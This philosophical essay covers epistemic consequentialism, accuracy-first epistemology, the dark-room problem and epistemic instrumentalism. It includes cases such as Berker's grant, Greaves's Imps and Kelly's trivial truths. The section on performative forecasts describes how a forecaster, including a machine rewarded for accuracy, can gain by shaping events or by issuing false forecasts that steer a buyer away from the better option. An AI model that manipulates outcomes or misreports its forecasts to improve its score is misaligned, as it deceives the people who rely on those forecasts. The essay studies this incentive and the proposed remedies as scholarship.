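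An agent whose only goal was to hold true beliefs could believe every proposition and its negation, and one whose only goal was to avoid false beliefs could believe nothing. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, traces this point to William James. Because of this problem, most philosophers who write about the goals of belief include both goals. An agent with both has to weigh gains on some questions against losses on others, and it may do best by getting one question wrong on purpose.

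### A false belief that pays for many true ones

In an example that Berker takes from Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton, a scientist applies for a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers. After long and careful thought, she has concluded that God doesn't exist, and she lies too badly to fool the review board. If she came to believe in God, she would get the grant, and her research would give her many new true beliefs and correct many false ones.

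Suppose a true belief is worth 2 points and a false one loses 3. The scientist thinks converting would replace a true belief with a false one, a loss of 5 points. Three extra true beliefs from her research would add 6 points, which outweighs the loss. The false belief might also distort her views on related subjects, but a big enough research program would outweigh that too.

Epistemic consequentialism is the view that what we should believe depends on what best promotes some epistemic value, usually accuracy. It seems to imply that the scientist would be justified in believing in God. Berker thinks this is plainly wrong, and blames the view for ignoring what he calls the separateness of propositions. He is adapting an old complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it allows a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Some sacrifices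 of one person's interests for another's are acceptable in ethics, but Berker holds that no such trade-off is acceptable between beliefs, because a belief's benefits for other beliefs have no bearing on whether it is justified.

His target is a theory of how to assess beliefs that applies to people whether or not they want the truth. An agent that wants accuracy above all is in a different position, because the false belief serves that goal. According to *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, a paper on the norms of inquiry, someone who wants the most accurate beliefs possible has a practical reason to accept such exchanges, but may end up with epistemically irrational beliefs.

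If that is right, wanting accuracy for its own sake doesn't guarantee respect for evidence. The scientist's instrumental and epistemic rationality conflict even though she wants only accuracy. Believing in proportion to her evidence is only a means for her, so she should abandon it when something else works better, just as the collector should stop forecasting when the stamps come free.

Consequentialists can try to avoid Berker's verdict by restricting which consequences count. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, usually count only the beliefs that a process produces directly. The process of believing whatever will win a grant produces one false belief about God directly, and the true beliefs come later, from the research. Berker replies that nothing in consequentialism explains the restriction. If the goal is true belief, it is odd to ignore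 the true beliefs that a process produces indirectly.

Counting only direct results still lets correct beliefs make up for incorrect ones in some cases. In a well-known example from this debate, a man judges that every number he considers is not prime. Only 78,498 of the first million whole numbers are prime, so his method is right for about 92% of them. But being right about 8, 9 and 10 does nothing to justify his belief that 7 is not prime.

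Another restriction limits the goal to the present. Richard Foley described the epistemic goal as *now* believing what is true and *now* not believing what is false, which makes the scientist's future discoveries irrelevant. Berker objects that deliberation takes time, so someone who cares only about being right at this moment has no reason to spend ten minutes working out an answer. Nor does Good's theorem give such a person a reason to gather evidence, because it applies only to agents that care how things turn out afterward. An agent with Foley's goal would turn down the grant, but it would also have no motive to do any research.

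Berker also offers a case that neither restriction blocks. A man is puzzling over a paradox of three equally plausible propositions, and he knows that exactly one of them is false. He gives up and goes back to believing all three. This gives him two true beliefs and one false one at the same moment, whereas suspending judgment would have given him no beliefs, true or false. If a false belief is more than twice as bad as a true one is good, a paradox with more propositions makes the same point. Berker thinks the man should suspend judgment until he can single out one proposition as less plausible.

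This is weaker evidence of a sacrifice than the grant is. Each of the three propositions has a two-thirds chance of being true, so on some ways of weighing truth against error each belief is worth holding on its own, and the man doesn't give up one to benefit the others. The case is odd because he believes propositions he knows to be inconsistent. An agent with credences can avoid this by giving each proposition a credence of 2/3. Its Brier scores then add up to 0.67, compared with 0.75 if it gives each one 0.5 and 1 if it is certain of all three.

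### Denying what is in plain view

The problem also arises for credences, as in "Imps", a puzzle that Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *y*, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − *y*/2 of coming out in a minute. That chance is one half if she is certain of what she sees, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

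Whatever *y* is, Emily does best to match her credence about each of the ten children to the chance that the child will come out. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate her expected total Brier score for all eleven credences:

$$(1-y)^2 + 10\cdot\frac{y}{2}\left(1-\frac{y}{2}\right) = 1 + 3y - 1.5y^2$$

Emily's total inaccuracy rises with *y*, her confidence that the visible child is there. If she is certain the child is there, the total is 2.5, all from the ten other children, about whom she can do no better than guess. If she denies it, the total is only 1, all from that false belief. So if Emily wants only accuracy, and can control her beliefs, she should deny that the child is there.

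The result depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With *n* children there, honesty gives a total inaccuracy of *n*/4, and denial still gives 1. Honesty is therefore better with three children or fewer. With exactly four, the total is 1 whatever Emily believes about the child in front of her, and with five or more she does best to deny that the child is there.

A different scoring rule would change the details. The log score imposes an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in something true, so it rules out complete denial. But Emily would still minimize her expected penalty by lowering her credence in the visible child to around 6%. Her expected penalty would then be about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she believed what she saw. Konek and Levinstein remark that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which sacrificing accuracy about one proposition to gain accuracy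 about others gives the best result.

Accuracy-first epistemology treats accuracy as the basic epistemic good and tries to derive other requirements from it, including the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. Some of its defenders reply that Emily's act of adopting a credence should be assessed separately from the state of having it. The idea comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who described a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he does, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in her record. Actions are good when they make the world fit what the agent wants, and beliefs are good when they fit the world.

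Konek and Levinstein therefore hold the world fixed when they assess a set of credences. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and is certain that the child on the grass isn't there. The child is still there, and the other ten are certain to come out. Her Brier score is 1, while someone certain of all eleven facts would score 0. Emily knows that those credences would be more accurate than hers. She can't adopt them, because believing in the visible child would change what the others do, but on Konek and Levinstein's account she is still epistemically irrational. She avoids this only if she is certain of the visible child and 50% confident about each of the others, because she then expects no other credences to score better.

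Konek and Levinstein compare the bribe to a man's plan for making sure his partner likes her birthday present. He could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This might match the present to her desires more reliably than paying attention to what she likes, but it does so by changing her desires when he should be choosing a present to fit them.

They accept that their standard sometimes requires people to hold credences they know will be less accurate than others they could have had. They also agree that if Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is the best way to get it. But they consider this a practical judgment, like the judgment that someone who loves accuracy should build the Large Hadron Collider or read her sister's diary. In their view, failing to do these things isn't epistemically irrational. The reply preserves a theory of epistemic rationality, but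 it doesn't give an agent who cares only about accuracy any reason to follow that theory.

This makes the final-value claim harder to defend. If every rational agent valued accuracy for its own sake and took effective means to it, Emily would have reason to deny what she can plainly see. A defender can reply that other values would outweigh the gain in accuracy, or that rational agents value a particular kind of accuracy.

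### Discovering truths and creating them

*Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* describes a biologist who comes across a small isolated ecosystem whose future is very hard to predict. If she watches it, she will stay uncertain about much of it. If she burns it to ash, she can be almost sure of its future. Burning it would seem to be the better choice if accuracy were her final goal, but nobody thinks that good inquiry requires it. She would be creating truths that are easy to know, while inquiry aims to discover truths that are already there.

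One could object that ash is disorderly, so describing it exactly would take more information than describing the living plants. The paper answers this by changing the example to let her convert the whole ecosystem into a diamond and bury it in concrete. A better objection is that she would never learn how the plants and animals would have developed. But if many parts of the ecosystem are unobservable and it will outlive her, she may not learn much about that by watching either, and she could still gain more from the fire.

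Unlike the scientist and Emily, the biologist doesn't have to believe anything against her evidence. Once she has lit the fire, she is fully justified in being confident that only ash will remain. An agent that wants accuracy can therefore meet every standard of evidence and still simplify the world to make its forecasts accurate.

The paper considers restricting the aim of inquiry to matters that the agent's present actions can't affect. Suppose someone wants to know where a flock of birds will be next January. She can't track them, but she could trap them and keep them in her basement. Under the restriction, knowing that they are in the basement doesn't further her aim, because she put them there. She would need to know how their location depends on what she does, including where they would go if she left them alone, and trapping them makes that much harder to find out.

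The same restriction would lead Emily to reject her bribe. What the ten children do depends on her, so only her credence about the visible child would count, and the penalty for it, (1 − *y*)², is lowest when she is certain that the child is there. But the restriction doesn't rule out the grant, because the facts the scientist hopes to learn don't depend on whether she gets the money. Foley's restriction to the present rules out the grant but not Emily's bribe, because she holds all eleven credences at once. A consequentialist who wanted to reject both bribes would need both restrictions, and would have to justify each. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* leaves open what is wrong with creating truths, though its examples make it fairly convincing that something is.

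### Why brains don't settle in dark rooms

Some neuroscientists think that people and other animals already have something like accuracy as their basic goal. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a living thing that persists must keep its sensory surprise low. Surprise is the log-score penalty again, −ln *P* for an observation to which the organism's model gave probability *P*. Friston's "free energy" is never lower than this surprise, and a brain could estimate it more easily. An organism can reduce its errors by changing its predictions, as in perception, or by acting to make its predictions true. For example, someone who predicts that her arm will be raised can raise it.

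One objection is that if animals tried to minimize surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because hardly any place is more predictable. This case is like the burned ecosystem, except that the agent moves to a dull place instead of making one.

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answered that surprise depends on what an organism expects. Animals have evolved to expect to eat, move about and meet other animals, so they find an empty room surprising and leave it. Only a creature adapted to dark rooms would be content to stay in one.

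The answer works in theory. Suppose an animal expects to eat each day with probability 0.9. In the room it never eats, so its surprise about food is −ln 0.1, or 2.30, every day. Outside, where it eats on 80% of days, its average surprise is about 0.54, so it should go out. An animal that expected to eat with probability 0.01 should stay in, because its surprise would be 0.01 a day in the room and an average of 3.69 outside.

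But the animal could also reduce its surprise by learning. Suppose its confidence of 0.9 came from having eaten on all eight days of its life so far, and that it updates by Laplace's rule. After 80 days in the room without food, it would expect to eat with probability 9/90, or 0.1, and another hungry day would bring a surprise of only 0.11. Outside, even a perfectly calibrated animal would have an average surprise of 0.50. A real animal would starve well before the 80 days were up, but the goal of predicting its meals gives it no reason to avoid starving.

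The animal will leave the room only if it keeps expecting food despite the evidence. Such an expectation functions as a desire and hardly resembles a prediction. Colin Klein raised the problem of motivation in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018), and Sun and Firestone returned to it in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They object that explaining eating by saying that hungry people predict food only renames desire, and doesn't explain why people "predict" food and not hunger.

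Defenders of the theory can reply that the renaming is legitimate. As the example of the two salerooms showed, different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices, and a theorist may prefer to represent the values as beliefs. That may be useful mathematically, but it doesn't show that organisms have accuracy as a terminal goal in the ordinary sense, because the expectations that drive their behavior don't follow the evidence. If the theorist lets every expectation follow the evidence, the dark room becomes attractive again.

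An agent could also value learning rather than low error. Engineers who want machines to explore sometimes reward them for observations they predicted badly. This gets a machine out of the dark room, but the machine can then get stuck in front of anything random. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let their agent change the channel, and the agent learned to solve the maze much more slowly. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding a machine for *improvement* in its predictions. Neither a dark room nor a screen of static offers much improvement for long, because the machine soon has nothing more to learn about the room and can never learn to predict the static. Such a machine behaves more like a curious person, but it would stop exploring any subject it had mastered, because accurate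 beliefs alone would earn it no reward.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

James's climber wanted to live, so he did well to choose the more confident of two accurate credences. If he had wanted only accuracy, he would have had no reason to prefer it. In a case that Konek and Levinstein take from Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence *y* that he will succeed. His expected Brier score is *y*(1 − *y*), which is zero, the best possible score, both when he is sure he will succeed (*y* = 1) and when he is sure he will fall (*y* = 0).

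By Konek and Levinstein's standard, every credence Bob could have is rational, because each one matches the chance it produces. But Alice's insecure boss will promote her with a chance of 1 − *x*, where *x* is her own credence that she will get the promotion, so only a credence of 0.5 matches the resulting chance. If the boss is instead certain to promote her when her credence is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise, no credence matches, and Konek and Levinstein conclude that she will be epistemically irrational whatever she believes.

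Public forecasts can affect events in the same way. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, and a forecast that a stamp will sell out may send buyers to the shop. Economists and computer scientists call such forecasts "performative". Suppose that when a forecaster reports a probability *p* that the stamp will sell out, the chance that it does becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

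$$(0.1+0.8p)(1-p)^2+(0.9-0.8p)\,p^2 = 0.1+0.6p-0.6p^2$$

The only report that matches the chance it brings about is 0.5, and it has the worst expected score of all.

| Report | Resulting chance | Part of the score due to uncertainty | Part due to misreporting | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
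| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A report of 0 is wrong, since the stamp will sell out one time in ten. But it makes the event much easier to predict. Misreporting adds only 0.01 to the forecaster's loss, while the lower uncertainty reduces it by 0.16. A report of 1 would do equally well. As long as the probability moves away from 0.5, the forecaster has no preference between a sellout and a full shelf, just as Bob has none between the far side and the bottom of the chasm.

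In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. They also derive limits on how far apart the two can be, and in their simulations the gap was often substantial. For events with two possible outcomes, they prove that if the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the best report as close as one likes to an accurate one, but that no scoring rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes.

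A rule that works for the stamp shows how this is possible, and what is wrong with it. Suppose a forecaster who reports *x* gets $e^{100x}(1.01-x)$ points if the stamp sells out and $e^{100x}(0.01-x)$ points if it doesn't, and tries to get as many points as possible. If the report had no influence, the forecaster would do best by reporting honestly, as with the Brier score. When the chance is 0.1 + 0.8*x*, the expected number of points is $e^{100x}(0.11-0.2x)$, which is highest at *x* = 0.54. The chance is then 0.532, so the report is off by less than a percentage point. But this rule puts vastly more points at stake for high reports than for low ones. A forecaster with many events to consider would put nearly all its effort into the likely ones and care little about its mistakes on the rest.

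Changing the forecaster's aim may be easier than changing the rule. Suppose it treats the chance as fixed each time and tries to match it. Starting from a report of 0, it sees the stamp sell out 10% of the time and reports 0.1. The chance then becomes 0.18, so it reports 0.18, and after ten revisions its report is about 0.45. It ends up very close to 0.5, because each change in the report moves the chance by only 80% as much. This forecaster makes its reports more accurate without considering how they affect the world, much as Konek and Levinstein's standard assesses a belief with the facts held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that aims of this kind, unlike the aim of getting the best possible score, favor accurate reports.

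Whether a machine learns to influence the events it forecasts may therefore depend heavily on how it is trained. If it adjusts its forecasts to fit a fixed record of past events, it gets no benefit from influencing events. But if it is rewarded after its forecasts have affected events, it could learn to use that influence, even when its designers reward only accuracy.

An agent's reports can also differ from its beliefs. The forecaster that reports 0 presumably knows that the chance is 0.1. If it cared about the accuracy of its own credences and not about its published scores, it could still report 0 while privately holding a credence of 0.1, which has an expected Brier score of 0.09. Its beliefs would follow the evidence perfectly, but its forecast would mislead everyone who read it. So an agent that wants only accurate beliefs, and has them, may still be dishonest.

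The incentive is especially troublesome when people use forecasts to decide what to do. Suppose a buyer can visit a north or a south saleroom, and the chance of finding a rare stamp is 0.5 in the north and 0.1 in the south. The buyer goes wherever the forecast is higher, and the forecaster's score depends only on the place the buyer visits. An honest forecaster sends the buyer north and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that instead reports 0.05 for the north and 0.1 for the south sends the buyer south and improves its expected score to 0.09, and its false forecast for the north is never checked because the buyer doesn't go there.

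Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes to remove this incentive by making forecasters compete. Two forecasters with the same information both report, and each one's score is its own penalty minus its rival's. Suppose both give the north 0.05 to keep the buyer away. If one switches to the honest 0.5, and the buyer acts on the higher forecast, the buyer goes north. The honest forecaster then expects a penalty of 0.25 and its rival about 0.45, which puts the honest one ahead by about 0.20. Sending the buyer somewhere predictable no longer helps a forecaster by itself, because it reduces both penalties equally. Hudson proves that such competition lets a decision-maker identify and take the option they prefer. However, each forecaster now aims to be more accurate than its rival, which is a different goal from being accurate, and the result depends on the two not cooperating.

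## Reasons to believe without a wish for the truth

An agent that wants accuracy above everything may have a motive to believe something its evidence counts against, as the scientist did with her grant. The idle stamp collector raises the opposite problem. It heard a single rumor that auction prices had doubled and became certain that they had. Most people would say it ought not to believe this on such weak evidence, but if nothing it wants depends on auction prices, it is hard to say what reason it has to give up the belief.

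A reason here is a consideration that counts in favor of doing or believing something. A hypothetical reason depends on the agent's goals, as a walker's reason to carry an umbrella depends on her wanting to stay dry. A categorical reason applies to an agent whatever its goals. Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that epistemic norms, such as "believe what your evidence supports", have authority because following them serves the agent's goals. Its opponents, often called intrinsicalists, think it is a basic fact, not explained by people's goals, that people have reason to believe what their evidence supports.

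### Epistemology as engineering

Science can describe how people form beliefs, but a description doesn't settle how they ought to form them. This is an old difficulty for philosophers who want to fit knowledge and belief into the scientific picture of the world, and Jaegwon Kim pressed it in 1988. Naturalists usually answer with W. V. Quine's idea that normative epistemology is "a branch of engineering", concerned with "efficacy for an ulterior end, truth or prediction". An engineering handbook specifies how thick a beam ought to be, on the assumption that builders want the floor to hold. Given that goal, the "ought" amounts only to a fact about beams and loads. In the same way, the rule that forecasters ought to record their misses means that such records improve forecasts.

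Other instrumentalists chose different goals. Larry Laudan treated the rules of scientific method as hypothetical imperatives, which a scientist is justified in following to the extent that she has good reason to think they will promote the ends of inquiry. Richard Foley defined rational belief relative to the goal of now having true beliefs and no false ones. Hilary Kornblith (1993) did not assume a special interest in truth, because he thought that wanting anything gives a person reason to care about truth.

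The view appeals to naturalists because the relation between means and ends seems unmysterious. Anyone can study whether a method leads to true beliefs, and the view doesn't require a further, irreducible fact that evidence has authority over us. It would also give a single account of reasons for belief and action.

Christopher Cowie (2014) added an argument from coincidence. Everyone agrees that following the evidence is extremely useful. Intrinsicalists hold that it also has an authority that doesn't depend on its usefulness, and Cowie thinks they can't explain why the same habits would have both. They could reply that both come from a connection with truth, since following the evidence is useful largely because it leads to truth, and its authority might come from that too. This would explain why the two go together, but not why truth should have any authority over someone to whom it isn't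 useful.

### Kelly's argument

Thomas Kelly (2003) argued that reasons to believe don't depend on goals in the way instrumentalism requires. His argument has three premises:

1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if having a true belief about it would serve some goal of hers.
2. For each person, there are many subjects on which true beliefs would serve none of her goals.
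3. Someone who comes across strong evidence on such a subject still has an epistemic reason to believe what it supports.

If all three are true, instrumentalism is false.

Kelly supports the second premise with his own case. He doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He doesn't prefer having true beliefs about these things to having false ones or none. Yet if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has strong reason to believe it. He adds that his reasons would have been exactly the same if he had looked for the evidence because he wanted to know.

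The best support for the third premise is a comparison between two imagined readers of the same biography of Russell. One is reading it for an article on left-handed philosophers, the other to pass the time on a train. Both reach a letter in which Russell complains about right-handed scissors. It would be strange to say that the letter gives only the first reader a reason to believe Russell was left-handed.

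In another of Kelly's cases, learning the truth would frustrate a goal. He hasn't seen a certain film and wants not to know how it ends. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* adapts the case to Max, who has missed the last episode of his favorite series and plans to watch it after work. In the morning, a colleague comes up to him shouting that a certain character has died. Max would much rather not believe this, but he now has excellent reason to.

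The argument concerns only what to believe once someone has the evidence. Kelly has no reason to research Russell's handedness, and Max had a good reason to avoid his colleagues that morning. An instrumentalist can therefore be right about when to gather information, the subject of Good's theorem, but wrong about what that information gives people reason to believe.

Kelly expects instrumentalists to reply that everyone wants the truth. Kant thought advice about happiness could leave out "if you want to be happy" because everybody does, and perhaps advice about belief can leave out "if you want the truth" for the same reason. One could say that even Max wants the truth a little but wants the suspense more. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* points out that this doesn't work for Humphrey's siblings, who have no stronger competing goal. Kelly also rejects the suggestion that believing something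 automatically gives a person the aim of truth, but whether it does depends on what a belief is.

The first premise is open to doubt. Many philosophers now think that a person's reason to take the means to an end comes from her having reason to pursue the end, not merely from wanting it. If so, Kelly's indifference doesn't settle whether he has such a reason, because he might have reason to care anyway. The handout also raises a difficulty for the instrumentalists. Means-end rationality ordinarily governs intentions. Someone who intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now is irrational if she doesn't intend to leave. Similarly, someone who wants true beliefs about Russell should intend to visit a library, but nothing follows about what she should believe.

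### Eighteen motes of dust

Stephen Grimm (2009) used trivial truths to argue against the version of epistemic consequentialism that counts only true and false beliefs. In his example, someone idly counts the motes of dust on a desktop while distracted and concludes that there are eighteen. The belief is unjustified because, after such sloppy counting, it is little more than a guess.

Grimm asks whether the truth about the number of dust motes is worth having. If only truths about interesting or important matters have value, nothing of value is at stake, and calling a belief about the motes unjustified should be out of place, but it isn't. If every truth has value, then the exact number of motes is worth knowing for its own sake, which Grimm finds "deeply implausible".

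The example of counting dust needs to be changed, because someone who counts dust has at least a slight interest in how much there is. A better example would be a belief about the amount of dust that forms automatically while someone is looking for a pen. The amount must also have no bearing on anything else that matters.

Ernest Sosa suggested that people can judge how well something serves the basic values of a practice without thinking the practice worthwhile. For example, a judge at a stone-skimming contest can mark down a clumsy throw even if she thinks the sport is pointless. Grimm replies that calling a belief unjustified also criticizes the believer, and that someone who accepts the criticism seems to have a reason to reconsider the belief.

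Sosa and Grimm disagree about what "rightly" means in the standard claim that anything with beliefs is rightly assessed by the accuracy of those beliefs or the evidence for them. For Sosa, the assessment can be correct without giving the believer a reason to change, while Grimm wants it to give some such reason. Grimm is convincing about beliefs in general but less so about counting dust motes. Hardly anyone would reproach a man for miscounting them, and someone who did would probably suspect him of being careless about more important things.

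### What the norms require and why anyone should follow them

Côté-Bouchard separates two claims that instrumentalists have often conflated. Norm-instrumentalism, which is about what epistemic norms require, holds that being epistemically rational consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding errors. Source-instrumentalism, which is about the authority of epistemic norms, holds that people have reason to follow them, whatever those norms require, because and to the extent that doing so serves people's ends.

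Whether an epistemic norm applies to someone and whether she has reason to follow it are separate questions, and either could depend on her ends without the other doing so. Suppose a law requires all adults to register their dogs. Whether the law applies to someone depends on her age, but that doesn't settle whether anyone has a good reason to obey it. A philosopher could think that epistemic norms apply only to people with epistemic ends, but that their authority comes from morality or from God. Another could think that epistemic norms tell everyone to follow the evidence, but that a person has reason to comply only when it helps her get what she wants.

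Kelly's cases count against both source-instrumentalism and norm-instrumentalism, but more strongly against the second. A critic of source-instrumentalism must show that someone with no interest in Russell's hands has a genuine reason to believe the biography. The case against norm-instrumentalism requires only that believing it is epistemically rational for him, which is much harder to deny.

The most popular replies to Kelly can't save norm-instrumentalism, because they appeal to practical goals. If believing the truth about Russell helped Kelly to buy a house, the belief would be practically useful, but norm-instrumentalism requires it to serve an *epistemic* end. The usual motives for instrumentalism don't support norm-instrumentalism either. If epistemic norms are instructions for reaching the truth, Kim can still ask whether science shows that anyone ought to follow them. Cowie's coincidence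 also concerns only the authority of epistemic norms. Instrumentalists would therefore lose little by giving up norm-instrumentalism. They could agree that the idle collector's belief about prices is epistemically irrational, and deny only that this gives the collector any reason to change it.

### Whether every truth serves a purpose

One reply to Kelly is that every true belief has some value, even one about Humphrey's siblings. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, object that many truths seem to have no value and that some are better not known. They quote Patrick Bondy, who finds it "dogmatic and a little bit desperate" to insist that everyone values every truth. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't show that reasons to believe come from a person's goals. If truths are valuable whether or not anyone wants them, Kelly may well have a reason to believe that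 Russell was left-handed, whatever his goals are.

Kornblith still ties the reason to care about truth to a person's goals, but argues that anyone who wants anything has such a reason. Someone choosing between two toasters has to work out what would follow from buying each, put a value on the results and do some arithmetic. If her beliefs are true, she will find out which toaster serves her interests better, whatever those interests are.

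Kornblith's argument applies most clearly to truths that bear on a choice. Hannon and Woodard imagine someone who decides, without evidence, that Central Park contains exactly 1,765,920 blades of grass. To criticize him on Kornblith's grounds, one would have to explain how the grass affects something he wants, such as a new sweater or a vacation.

Believing the truth can also do harm. Alexei has very good evidence that his wife Anna is having an affair. He values his marriage as highly as anything, and he knows that if he stops believing in her fidelity, he will treat her coldly and she will leave. He therefore convinces himself that she is faithful. This may be the most effective way to get what he wants most, but he still believes against his evidence.

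Mark Schroeder (2007) suggested that any truth might matter to what a person wants. If Mary wants a new pair of shoes, for example, a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to a chain of other mistakes that eventually makes the shoes harder to get. A dull fact might also become important later. In Côté-Bouchard's example, Nancy has no wish to know the official beverage of Delaware, which a reliable friend tells her is milk, but knowing it might some day win her a million dollars on a quiz show.

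A remote chance of a benefit gives only a very weak reason. If Nancy has one chance in a billion of meeting that question, knowing the answer is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Yet her evidence seems to give her a strong reason to believe that the beverage is milk, as strong as if she were on her way to the studio. If someone offered her a dollar to believe that it was orange juice, she would gain a thousand times as much from the false belief. An instrumentalist can refuse to count the dollar as an epistemic reason, but still has to explain why the strength of epistemic reasons depends so closely on the evidence and hardly changes with the stakes. Mary's case has a further weakness, because a mistake about Jupiter might also lead her, through a series of lucky errors, to a better shoe shop.

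Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, points out that a small benefit can be reason enough to believe what the evidence supports when doing so is nearly effortless. Resisting such a belief is usually harder, just as it is hard for someone who is reading to believe that they aren't. This explains fairly well why people may as well believe trivial truths, but it doesn't help with Max or Alexei, who lose something important by believing the truth.

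Adam Leite (2007) and others assess the policy of following the evidence rather than each single belief. They argue that following the evidence about Delaware may bring Nancy nothing, but the practice serves her very well over time, so she has reason to follow the evidence in every case. Rule utilitarians defend keeping promises in a similar way, by the good that the rule does. The standard objection to them is that obeying a rule when one knows it will do no good is rule worship. Hannon and Woodard raise this objection against Leite's view with the example of a map. The map's reliability on most roads is no reason to follow it down a road where one has good grounds for thinking it wrong. If the defender allows exceptions for such cases, the appeal to rules no longer adds anything.

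The best answer is probably that people are bad at making exceptions. Someone who got used to ignoring evidence about trivial things might be unable to stop when something important came up. But then the benefit of the trivial belief is its effect on the believer's habits, so the argument again depends on what each belief brings about. An agent whose habits were not at risk, such as a machine that could relax its standards about auction prices and keep them for everything else, would have no such reason.

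Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal to the goals a person *should* have. Müller and Díaz call this the normative reply in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*. On Steglich-Petersen's version (2018), evidence alone only makes a belief permissible. A person ought to hold the belief if she also has practical reasons to find out the truth. For example, someone who treats a lawn with chemicals should want to know whether they harm the environment, and so ought to believe good evidence that they do. Kelly is permitted to believe that Russell was left-handed, but he does nothing seriously wrong if he doesn't.

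This view is quite plausible for people who fail to form a belief. Its implications are less clear for the collector, which has formed a belief on very poor evidence about a matter it has no practical reason to investigate. The word "should" also needs explaining. If the goals an agent should have depend on other goals it already has, Kelly can describe someone who lacks those other goals too. If they don't, the view relies on reasons that are not instrumental, and a naturalist will want to know where those reasons come from.

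### The comparison with health

All of these replies except Steglich-Petersen's are meant to supply a reason for belief in every one of Kelly's cases. Willoughby thinks this is a mistake, because usefulness varies with circumstances and it would be astonishing if any tool helped in every possible situation. So he accepts that evidence sometimes gives an agent no reason to believe anything, and tries to explain why it seems otherwise.

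Willoughby begins his explanation with health. Some people value health for its own sake, but people who never think about it also have reason to be healthy, because it helps with a career, a marriage or a game of basketball. He calls health an *embedded* goal, meaning that achieving it promotes many of an agent's other goals. Someone who doesn't feel like a walk this evening still has a reason to take one, so reasons of health are steadier than reasons that depend on passing wishes.

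Some goals are more deeply embedded than others. Earning money helps most people today, but it would have been useless to a prehistoric woman making a stone knife. Gathering resources would have helped her too, so it is the more deeply embedded goal.

An agent can have an embedded goal without being able to think of it. A child playing a first game of chess would do well to castle, even without having heard of the move, because it helps win games. This lets Willoughby answer Mathew Lockard's objection that young children and animals seem to have rational and irrational beliefs, yet may have no concept of truth and therefore no desire for it. On Willoughby's account, they don't need that desire as long as following the evidence helps them get the other things they want.

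He argues that following the evidence is one of the most deeply embedded goals. It helps people find coffee, plan for old age, earn others' trust and avoid alarming their friends by denying that there is a cup on the table. Even Max has many goals that following the evidence serves. If he refused to believe his colleague, the colleague would feel distrusted and might lose respect for him.

This gives Max a reason, but it seems to be the wrong one. His colleague's feelings have nothing to do with whether the character is dead, and if Max could act convincingly, he could spare those feelings without holding the belief. Willoughby would say that few people can deceive others so well, and that epistemic reasons get their steadiness from many goals together rather than from any single goal. That explains why Max nearly always has some reason to follow his evidence, but it doesn't fully explain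 why the reason appears to lie in the evidence itself.

Now suppose Max's only goal is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby holds that this Max has no epistemic reasons, and that he is neither epistemically rational nor irrational when he ignores what he has heard. Others can still observe that his belief doesn't conform to epistemic norms, but the observation has no authority over him. Willoughby is inclined to say the same about a brain that came into existence by chance in empty space, with no body and none of our goals, though he says he has no strong intuition about it.

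Many philosophers judge that even this stripped-down Max has reason to believe his colleague. Willoughby thinks they are applying a good rule of thumb too widely. Parents tell children to eat their vegetables without adding "if you want to be healthy", because the condition is almost always met. Similarly, people treat evidence as binding on everyone because they would rarely meet an agent for whom it isn't.

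The comparison is weakest here. Most people readily agree that a man with an hour to live no longer has any reason to eat vegetables, but they less readily agree that Max, who has no use for the truth, has no reason to believe what he has just heard. Willoughby can answer that the habit of deferring to evidence is stronger because the goal is more deeply embedded. He can also fairly say that judgments about a creature with one goal are poor evidence for anything. The idle collector is a somewhat less strange case. It has Willoughby's embedded goal as long as it has to make sure the stamps keep coming, and loses that goal only if the deliveries are so secure that none of its beliefs could affect them.

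### Goals that belong to a community

Michelle Dyke proposed in 2020 that the goals behind epistemic reasons belong to groups. On her view, a community that wants to know about the world develops standards for forming beliefs, and its members have reason to follow them because they are members. Nancy therefore has a reason to believe her friend about Delaware, even though the belief would serve none of her own goals. The proposal also explains why Alexei seems to have two kinds of reasons. His practical reasons come from his own goals and his epistemic reasons from his community's, so they can easily conflict.

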